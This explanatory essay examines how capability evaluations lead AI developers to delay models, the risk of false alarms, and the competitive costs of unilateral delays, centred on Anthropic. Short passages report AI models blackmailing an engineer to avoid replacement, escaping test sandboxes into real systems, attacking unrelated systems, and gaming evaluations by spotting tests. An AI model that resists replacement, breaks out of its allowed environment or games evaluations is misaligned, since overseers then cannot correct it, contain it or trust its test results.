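# The competitive cost of delaying an AI model on your own after a capability evaluation

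## How can a capability evaluation delay a model, and when is the delay a false alarm?

A unilateral delay is a developer's decision to postpone releasing an AI model when no law requires it and no rival has agreed to do the same. It often follows a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user make a weapon or break into computer systems. While the company holds its model back, rivals keep selling theirs and may take some of its users, revenue and influence over the industry. Whether the delay improves safety depends partly on whether the company interpreted its test results correctly.

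Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance the safeguards they will apply in response to worrying evaluation results. Safeguards are anything that reduces the risk from a model, including filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, that version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. At least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

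The central device in these documents is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. (The same document contains competitor clauses, passages that make some of the company's duties depend on what other developers do.)

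### From a score to a release decision

A threshold describes what people could do in the world with a model's help, which no test measures directly. Developers therefore run narrower tests, compare the scores with cut-offs they chose beforehand, ask outside experts to probe the model, and judge from all the evidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

In 2025, Anthropic's rule required the company to apply stronger protections to any model that had reached a threshold and, as Anthropic explained that May, to any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. So the company had to add safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, even if it had not established that the model had.

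The developer's next step depends largely on whether it has safeguards. If it does, it can release the model to everyone with the extra protections running, and most users may hardly notice. A restricted release goes further, either limiting the model to selected users or uses or adding filters strict enough to get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic did both at once with a later pair of models, giving only vetted people and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 while releasing Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. A developer delays the release when it has no safeguards it trusts or has not finished testing. A model near a threshold takes much longer to test than a clearly weak one.

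A developer can therefore shorten a delay by building the safeguards before it needs them, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2025.

### False alarms and misses

Set the developer's judgement against the true state of the model and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Developer judges that the model has, or may have, crossed the threshold | Developer judges that the model is below the threshold |
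|---|---|---|
| **Model is above the threshold** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **Model is below the threshold** | False alarm | Correct clearance |

The words "or may have" matter because a developer can accurately say that it cannot rule out a danger even when the model is below the threshold. This counts as a false alarm, because the company bears the cost of its response either way, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A sensible policy will predictably produce some false alarms, because a developer that demands more proof of safety will clear fewer dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones.

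### The case of Claude Opus 4

Concerns about biological risk led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, the first time it had used that level of protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect the same month, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

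In the most elaborate test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported in the system card, the technical document published with the release, that the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an "uplift" of 2.53 times. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with Opus 4, and 1.53 times for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical error that would have caused the plan to fail.

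The other biology tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks, scored over five attempts | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
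| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A complete, workable design for one pathogen | None |
| Four sets of laboratory-skill questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

On the planning trial, Opus 4's result of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic still declined to clear the model because the two figures were too close. The arithmetic supports that decision. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been exactly at the cut-off, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper threshold with that internet group, because five times 25% is 125%.

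The experts' impressions probably counted for as much as the scores. Deloitte's testers found substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) adds that some outside testers thought Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, called the activation precautionary, and reserved the right to return to the older protections if further study cleared the model.

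Anthropic did not delay Opus 4 when the ambiguous results came in, because it already had stronger protections ready. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to prepare them for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. The protections included classifiers, which are separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They also included a bounty for people who found ways around the classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all adding safeguards that year because internal tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

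### Why a score can overstate the danger

Test questions, or similar ones, can leak into a model's training data, so the model recalls answers instead of working them out. Anthropic found a small amount of leakage in computational biology tasks, where models could score very highly from prior knowledge or by searching the literature. Leakage does not explain the Opus 4 alarm, because those tasks were part of the tests for the next level up, ASL-4, which Anthropic ruled out anyway.

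A bigger problem for the Opus 4 judgement is that the tests involved writing a plan, which is much easier than carrying one out. A would-be attacker also has to obtain materials, keep working for months, and acquire tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that isn't written down. Anthropic itself called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real task.

Although the written plans were a weak proxy, Anthropic deliberately applied an uplift limit to them similar to the one from its threat analysis, so that it would err towards caution when clearing models. That choice is defensible, but it is likely to produce false alarms. Anthropic had seen the general problem before. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its current policy, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern".

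Evaluation scores can also understate what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. A developer that corrected only for inflated scores would have fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous abilities.

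### What later evidence showed

Four months after the release, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the decision as precautionary. It also disclosed a 2024 laboratory pilot in which participants with an earlier Claude did no better than those with the internet alone. The pilot had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so it provides very little evidence. By then, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

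The best evidence so far is a trial, partly funded by the Forum, that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

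The trial showed no apparent effect, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed one. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favoured the AI group, whose members got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

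The top of that range is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable. The comparison is loose, since one number concerns the chance of finishing a laboratory task and the other concerns marks for a written plan. Still, it suggests that the planning trial overstated what novices could do with AI in a laboratory, which makes a false alarm more plausible than it looked in May 2025 but does not establish one. Participants could switch freely among models, so the result is not a measurement of Opus 4. They had four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might spend far longer learning. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

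Later Claude models did reach the threshold, in Anthropic's view. The company says it will "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, and it judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 actually has that ability. If the Opus 4 alarm was false, it still led Anthropic to put safeguards in place before later models needed them.

### Why nobody can easily check afterwards

If a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, or the model may never have been able to help with one. The absence of an attack fits both explanations equally well. Because biological attacks are very rare, even a dangerous model with no safeguards could go a year without contributing to one, so a year without an attack would prove little. Investigators could show that an evaluation had missed a danger if they traced a catastrophe to the model, but no comparable event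 would reveal a false alarm.

The solution is to test the same model without its safeguards, under conditions close to the real task, as the laboratory trial was meant to do. Such trials are slow, so the commercial decision has usually been made before anyone can say whether the alarm was false. Hong and colleagues published nine months after Opus 4 came out, and its successor, Opus 4.1, was added to the trial before the last session.

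A change in the threshold could also turn a correct alarm into a false one, even if the model's capabilities stay the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition.

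### Alarms about behaviour

Tests also raise alarms about what a model does on its own, not just what it can do for someone who wants to misuse it. The Stack reported that in testing, Opus 4 tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer over an affair mentioned in emails. That result played no part in the ASL-3 decision.

This difference changes what counts as a false alarm. A capability alarm is false if the model lacks the ability. Writing a threatening email is easy, so the doubt about the blackmail result is whether the model would behave that way outside an artificial scenario. The remedies also differ. Filtering users' requests does little about a model that misbehaves unprompted, so the developer needs to retrain it, monitor it or further limit what it can access. Anthropic's current policy accordingly lists misaligned systems, those that might pursue harmful goals of their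 own, separately from weapons. A developer can address this entry with evidence that a model either cannot carry out serious sabotage or has no inclination to.

Some incidents raise alarm about both a model's capabilities and its behavior. The Next Web mentions a model that Anthropic withheld after it escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing, and emailed a researcher. Escaping took skill, but a more capable model that stayed in its sandbox would have caused less concern.

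## Why might one careful developer's delay make the world less safe?

A company that delays a model may lose sales whether or not the alarm was real. That loss is private. If a customer cancels one developer's subscription and takes out another's, the first company is poorer and the second is richer, but nobody is in more danger unless the second company takes less care. Anyone who says that the delay makes the world less safe has to defend five premises:

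1. The delay moves users, revenue, skilled staff or influence over policy from the developer to its rivals.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. The developer does not win the lost ground back quickly.
4. The developer would have used that ground to reduce the risks from AI.
5. The danger that the loss adds is greater than the harm that the delay prevents.

If a careful developer delays a model, users may move to models with weaker safeguards. The developer may also have less money and standing to study safety or press for good laws.

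A false alarm is enough to establish the last premise. The model could not have done the harm the developer feared, so the delay prevented none of it, and even a small loss of safety outweighs the benefit. A correct alarm can have nearly the same result if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because the delay then prevents harm for only a few weeks. But a false alarm does not establish the other four premises. If the rivals are just as careful, a developer that delays over a false alarm loses money but makes nobody less safe.

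### Who makes the argument

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could.

Anthropic added this concern to its own policy in February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced an earlier commitment to pause. The introduction describes "a collective action problem" in which the total risk depends on several developers, but the old rules bound only Anthropic. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations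 for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the passage is a forecast. It describes a pause in development, which stops work on new models. A developer that only postpones a release gives up less, because it can keep using the finished model internally.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the new version. It had been able to apply the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", but it thought that one company might be unable to meet the next levels. The research institute RAND, for example, had described its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also found that its test results tended to fall in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could neither clear a model nor make a strong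 case for action to governments and other companies. This is a problem for a developer that hopes others will follow its example, because rivals are least likely to wait over the results that are most likely to be false alarms.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter. He told TIME, in remarks reported by Futurism, that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". His claim is weaker than the one in the policy, because a pause that helps nobody costs the company money but doesn't make the world less safe. The pause would have to help the wrong companies to do that.

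Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, has defended the change at length. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused to raise the alarm would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks people take a proposal to slow down more seriously when it comes from a company that is winning.

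Much of Karnofsky's case is against promising a pause in advance. Many people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed attackers once they reached the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought might happen within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Such a heavy penalty also puts pressure on the people who assess the risk to find that a model is below the threshold, which could cause the misses the rule is meant to prevent.

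Karnofsky also argues that a company that had paused in May 2025 over the Opus 4 alarm would have struggled to justify it, because more than nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anybody can specify them well enough to make a commitment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a theory of what a careful developer should do near the front, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says such a developer can publish safety techniques for others to copy, attract recruits through responsible practices that rivals then feel pressure to match, and give the public detailed analyses of the risks. His main example is hiring. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies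 they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei thinks all these methods work better for the leading company. If he is right, they will work less well for a developer that loses its lead because of a delay.

### How much ground does the developer lose, and for how long?

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies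 are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The small gaps between companies can support the opposite conclusion as well. If the leaders are only months apart, a developer that slips behind may be back in front with its next good model. Six weeks could cost Anthropic first place for a time without costing it its place among the leading companies, and the policy's argument requires the larger loss, because a company in second or third place can still do safety research. (How many users and how much revenue a delay costs is a separate matter of measurement.)

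A developer that falls behind is more likely to stay behind if each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this has been happening across the industry since about summer 2026. A developer that starts training six weeks late then also gets the new model's help with research six weeks late, and the gap may widen. This is a reason to worry more about delays in training than delays in release. A company that withholds a finished model from customers can still use it to help develop the next one, although it then runs whatever risks the model poses inside the company.

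A developer that loses revenue does not necessarily lose staff or influence. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence that caution can attract talented people, so a developer that delays a model might lose customers but gain researchers. Karnofsky's view of influence was based on the politics of February. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. They gave up nothing by doing so, and Amodei had asked for the industry to slow down together. Still, a company that delayed a model in late 2026 was less likely to look deluded than Karnofsky had feared.

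Anthropic's record also suggests that a careful company can delay a model and stay in the race. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei counts a four-month delay to the company's Mythos model among the choices that hurt it commercially. Yet Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and in November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic might have grown faster without the delay, so its success does not show that the delay had no commercial cost.

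### Are the rivals less careful?

A user's move to another developer raises the danger only if that developer has weaker safeguards or behaves worse in some other way. The leading companies have often taken similar precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and all three added safeguards against biological risks in 2025.

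OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar failures. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, both companies disclosed that models had escaped during testing and got into real computer systems without permission. Both paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September, he said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

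Defenders of Anthropic can reply by citing Amodei, who describes the incidents at his company as less severe than the one at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile essay on the forum LessWrong, also credits the company with models that are plainly less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. So there may be a real difference, but its size matters, and so does which rival gains. Anthropic's policy passage is about the developers with the weakest protections. A business that cannot get the newest Claude seems more likely to turn to OpenAI or Google, which have their own frameworks. If so, each lost customer adds much less danger than the passage suggests.

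A developer is also a poor judge of whether it is the careful one. Suppose three companies each believe they are the safest. At most one is right, but all three have a reason not to wait, and together they produce the race that each says it cannot stop. Something like this already happens. Semafor reported in its coverage of version 3.0 that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) treats the belief that one can race more safely than the competition as the standard excuse of AI companies' leaders. He does not know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology on those grounds, but he insists that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require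 it.

Soares gives an example of how self-judgement can go wrong. When a television interviewer asked Amodei about the danger of AI killing everyone, Amodei replied in part that Coxon's warnings were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately.

Financial incentives make the problem worse, because the argument supports what a company would want to do anyway. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, when Amodei was proposing how the industry should govern its speed. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine but still objects to leaving the decision with the company.

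One of the developers that claim to be more careful than their rivals may still be right, and outsiders could help establish which. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators, such as METR, lasting employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices. If evaluators had the same access to several developers, a company could support its claim with their comparison instead of its own opinion of itself. That comparison would help show whether a customer's move to a rival adds to the danger.

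A careful company that releases a model early to keep its users from moving to less careful rivals can lose its advantage in care. If it releases as early as those rivals, with safeguards no better than theirs, its users gain nothing by staying. Chris Painter of METR feared a gradual version of this when Anthropic loosened its policy. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company excuses one small step after another without ever meeting a clear line.

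### Would the developer use its position to reduce risk?

A developer can use its lead over competitors to do safety work. While its next model was delayed, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic had already developed its biological classifiers because of its earlier rules, and it says some other companies have since built similar ones.

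But a developer can also use the same lead to move faster. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that in early November an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of similar complaints that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin had drawn up. The list says that Anthropic made deals for $500 billion of computing power, that it spends heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He pointed to strict biological filters, support for a California safety law, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the Mythos delay.

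Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, but he suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Both lists can be accurate, and together they leave the premise partly true. A careful developer spends some of its revenue on reducing risk and some on speeding up the race, so a delay that lowers its revenue reduces both kinds of spending.

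CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research before going further. If a developer does have such a plan, a false alarm uses up weeks of its lead on a harmless model, when those weeks might be far more useful later, with a dangerous one.

CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead left. The plan also depends on the developer's willingness to stop. A lead provides time for safety work only if the company eventually gives some of it up, and a company that sees every delay as a benefit to its rivals would never do so. The six-week delay is evidence in Anthropic's favour on this point, since the company gave up time for safety work though no rule required it to.

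People also disagree about whether the developer needs to be ahead at all. After a White House accord on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin included the remark in his list, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei concedes that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

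Anthropic's best evidence for the race to the top also comes from a time when it was behind. It published its first framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, and OpenAI soon followed with its own. Governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit, but being behind did not prevent others from copying it. Being behind may matter more for influencing laws, because politicians listen to large, successful companies. CA23 counts commercial success as extremely useful for this.

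*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this induces other companies to join both races. If a developer can set an example from second or joint first place, it could get most of the benefit of the race to the top while adding less to the race towards superintelligence.

Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree mainly about how much good practice can achieve. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, there is a strong case for keeping a company with good practices in the lead, even if its presence speeds up the field somewhat. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still "woefully inadequate", so rivals who copied it perfectly would remain dangerous and would have arrived sooner. Someone who agrees with him should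 worry less about a careful developer losing its lead and more about how fast the whole field is moving.

### What could the delay achieve?

A delay may have benefits besides preventing the harm the model would have done, and some of them do not depend on whether the model was dangerous. People usually count only the prevented harm, so they see no benefit to offset the losses from a delay after a false alarm.

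Rivals may slow down as well. Amodei says that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A new model from the leader shows competitors what is possible and gives them something to match, so they may feel less pressure to hurry when the leader waits. This would be true even if the model turned out to be harmless. Karnofsky instead expects competitors to speed up to take the leader's place. The effect probably varies from rival to rival. A company already using all its staff and computing power has little room to accelerate, while a company short of money or researchers could gain a great deal from the leader's absence. A brief delay to one release might also have very little effect either way, because rivals will have planned their own training months before.

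A delay can also help defenders. Software companies can fix weaknesses that the new model could find, health agencies can prepare for outbreaks, and the developer can finish its safeguards. A false alarm reduces this benefit but doesn't remove it, because preparations for a model that proves harmless may still be useful against the next one, as with Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.

A delay gives defenders extra time only until another developer releases a comparable model. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how much time a single developer can give defenders by waiting. Holding a model back may also deprive defenders of a good tool, since Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Releasing the model only to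 selected defenders would address that objection but would have a drawback of its own.

In his September essay, Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a ninth of a year, and it holds back only Anthropic's own next model. To gain a year or more, Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together, so that none of them sacrifices its commercial position.

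## How much does a delay cost a developer?

A developer that waits loses part of its model lead, the amount of time its best model is ahead of its rivals' best. It may also lose customers and revenue. The lost lead is the easiest of these losses to estimate, because researchers already track how quickly models improve.

### What six weeks is worth in capability

METR tracks AI progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve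 software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

If the trend continues, a delay of *d* months divides the length of task a developer's model can complete by 2^(*d*/3.6). For a six-week delay, or about 1.4 months, that factor is about 1.3. A developer on course for a model that can complete 27-hour tasks would instead have one that can complete 21-hour tasks.

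| Length of delay | Factor in task length | Time horizon, if it would otherwise be 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.09 | 25 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.30 | 21 hours |
| Three months | 1.78 | 15 hours |
| Four months | 2.16 | 12 hours |
| Six months | 3.17 | 9 hours |

These figures assume that the delay holds up all of the developer's work and not only the release.

The trend is also an average, but progress comes in jumps as developers release new models. If no rival releases anything during the six weeks, customers have nothing new to move to. If a rival releases a much better model in the first week, the developer may look a generation behind until it releases its own.

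The factor of 1.3 depends only on the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's results. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, which would put the six-week factor between about 1.27 and 1.34. One kind of systematic error, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

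It is less clear what a factor of 1.3 means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of task length are not always equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of this irregularity was in tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Today's best models can do much longer tasks, so a given multiple should now be roughly the same step in difficulty each time, provided the pattern also holds for tasks longer than those in the data.

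Customers may notice a smaller difference than the benchmark implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. On those numbers, a six-week delay sets a developer back by considerably less than a factor of 1.3 in the work that people actually give its models.

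### How far apart are the developers?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2026 the leading American companies had very similar scores.

| Developer | Highest-scoring model listed | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
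| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot (China, open weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

About four points separate OpenAI from Meta, and the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Converting points into time is also imprecise. Epoch AI equates an eight-point gap between open and closed models with a lag of four months, or two points a month. But OpenAI took more than eight months to gain eight points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or just under one point a month. At these rates, six weeks of progress is about 1.3 to 2.8 points.

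Subtracting that amount from Anthropic's score would have moved the company from third place to fourth, just behind Meta but ahead of Moonshot. OpenAI could have lost the same amount and stayed level with Google or slightly ahead. Both companies would have remained in the leading group as it stood that spring.

The two leaders were even closer by July. *The AI Colander*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on another index, at around 60. GPT-5.5 cost 28% less to run. When two models are that close, customers give up very little whether they leave the delayed developer or stay.

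Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

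Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed ones on cyber capabilities, a common reason for alarm. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months.

A four-month delay, like Anthropic's with Mythos, could therefore use up a developer's entire lead over free models on Epoch AI's general measure, or at most half of it on the private tests. Losing that lead matters commercially as well as for safety. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were adopting them because they were cheap, customizable and close to the frontier in performance. The committee wants the United States to build a competitor, so it has a reason to stress the threat.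 But the commercial logic is sound, because a developer has trouble charging high prices for the best model once a cheap one is nearly as good.

### Do customers leave, and do they come back?

OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenRouter's records of billions of requests, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The requests and answers totalled more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. All the researchers work for OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OpenRouter's business depends on customers wanting more than one model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they do.

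The researchers grouped users by the month they began using a model and counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly, but there were exceptions. For example, about 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. Of the GPT-4o Mini groups, only the one from the launch month stayed.

Aubakirova and colleagues think that some new models are the first that can do a particular job. Users who needed that job done build their systems around the model and then have little reason to switch. A developer has only a short time to win these users, because rivals soon catch up.

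On this account, even a brief delay could be expensive. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on 22 May, so the loyal May group consists of people who tried it in its first ten days. If Anthropic had held it back for six weeks, some of them might have waited, but others might have found a rival's model good enough.

The data cannot confirm the explanation, because the researchers could not see users' requests and so did not know which jobs a model had solved or why people left. People who try a model in its first days may simply be keener than those who come later. The figures also track individual models, not companies. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and anyone who upgraded to it had left Sonnet 4 by October but was still an Anthropic customer. Losses to rivals must therefore be smaller than the curves suggest, but the curves don't show by how much.

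OpenRouter's customers can also switch more easily than most, since the service is designed for changing models. That helps a returning developer as well as its rivals. Some DeepSeek users left and came back two or three months later, apparently after trying the alternatives, and the Chinese company MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic within a quarter. Few people seem to switch for price alone. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models with one another and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

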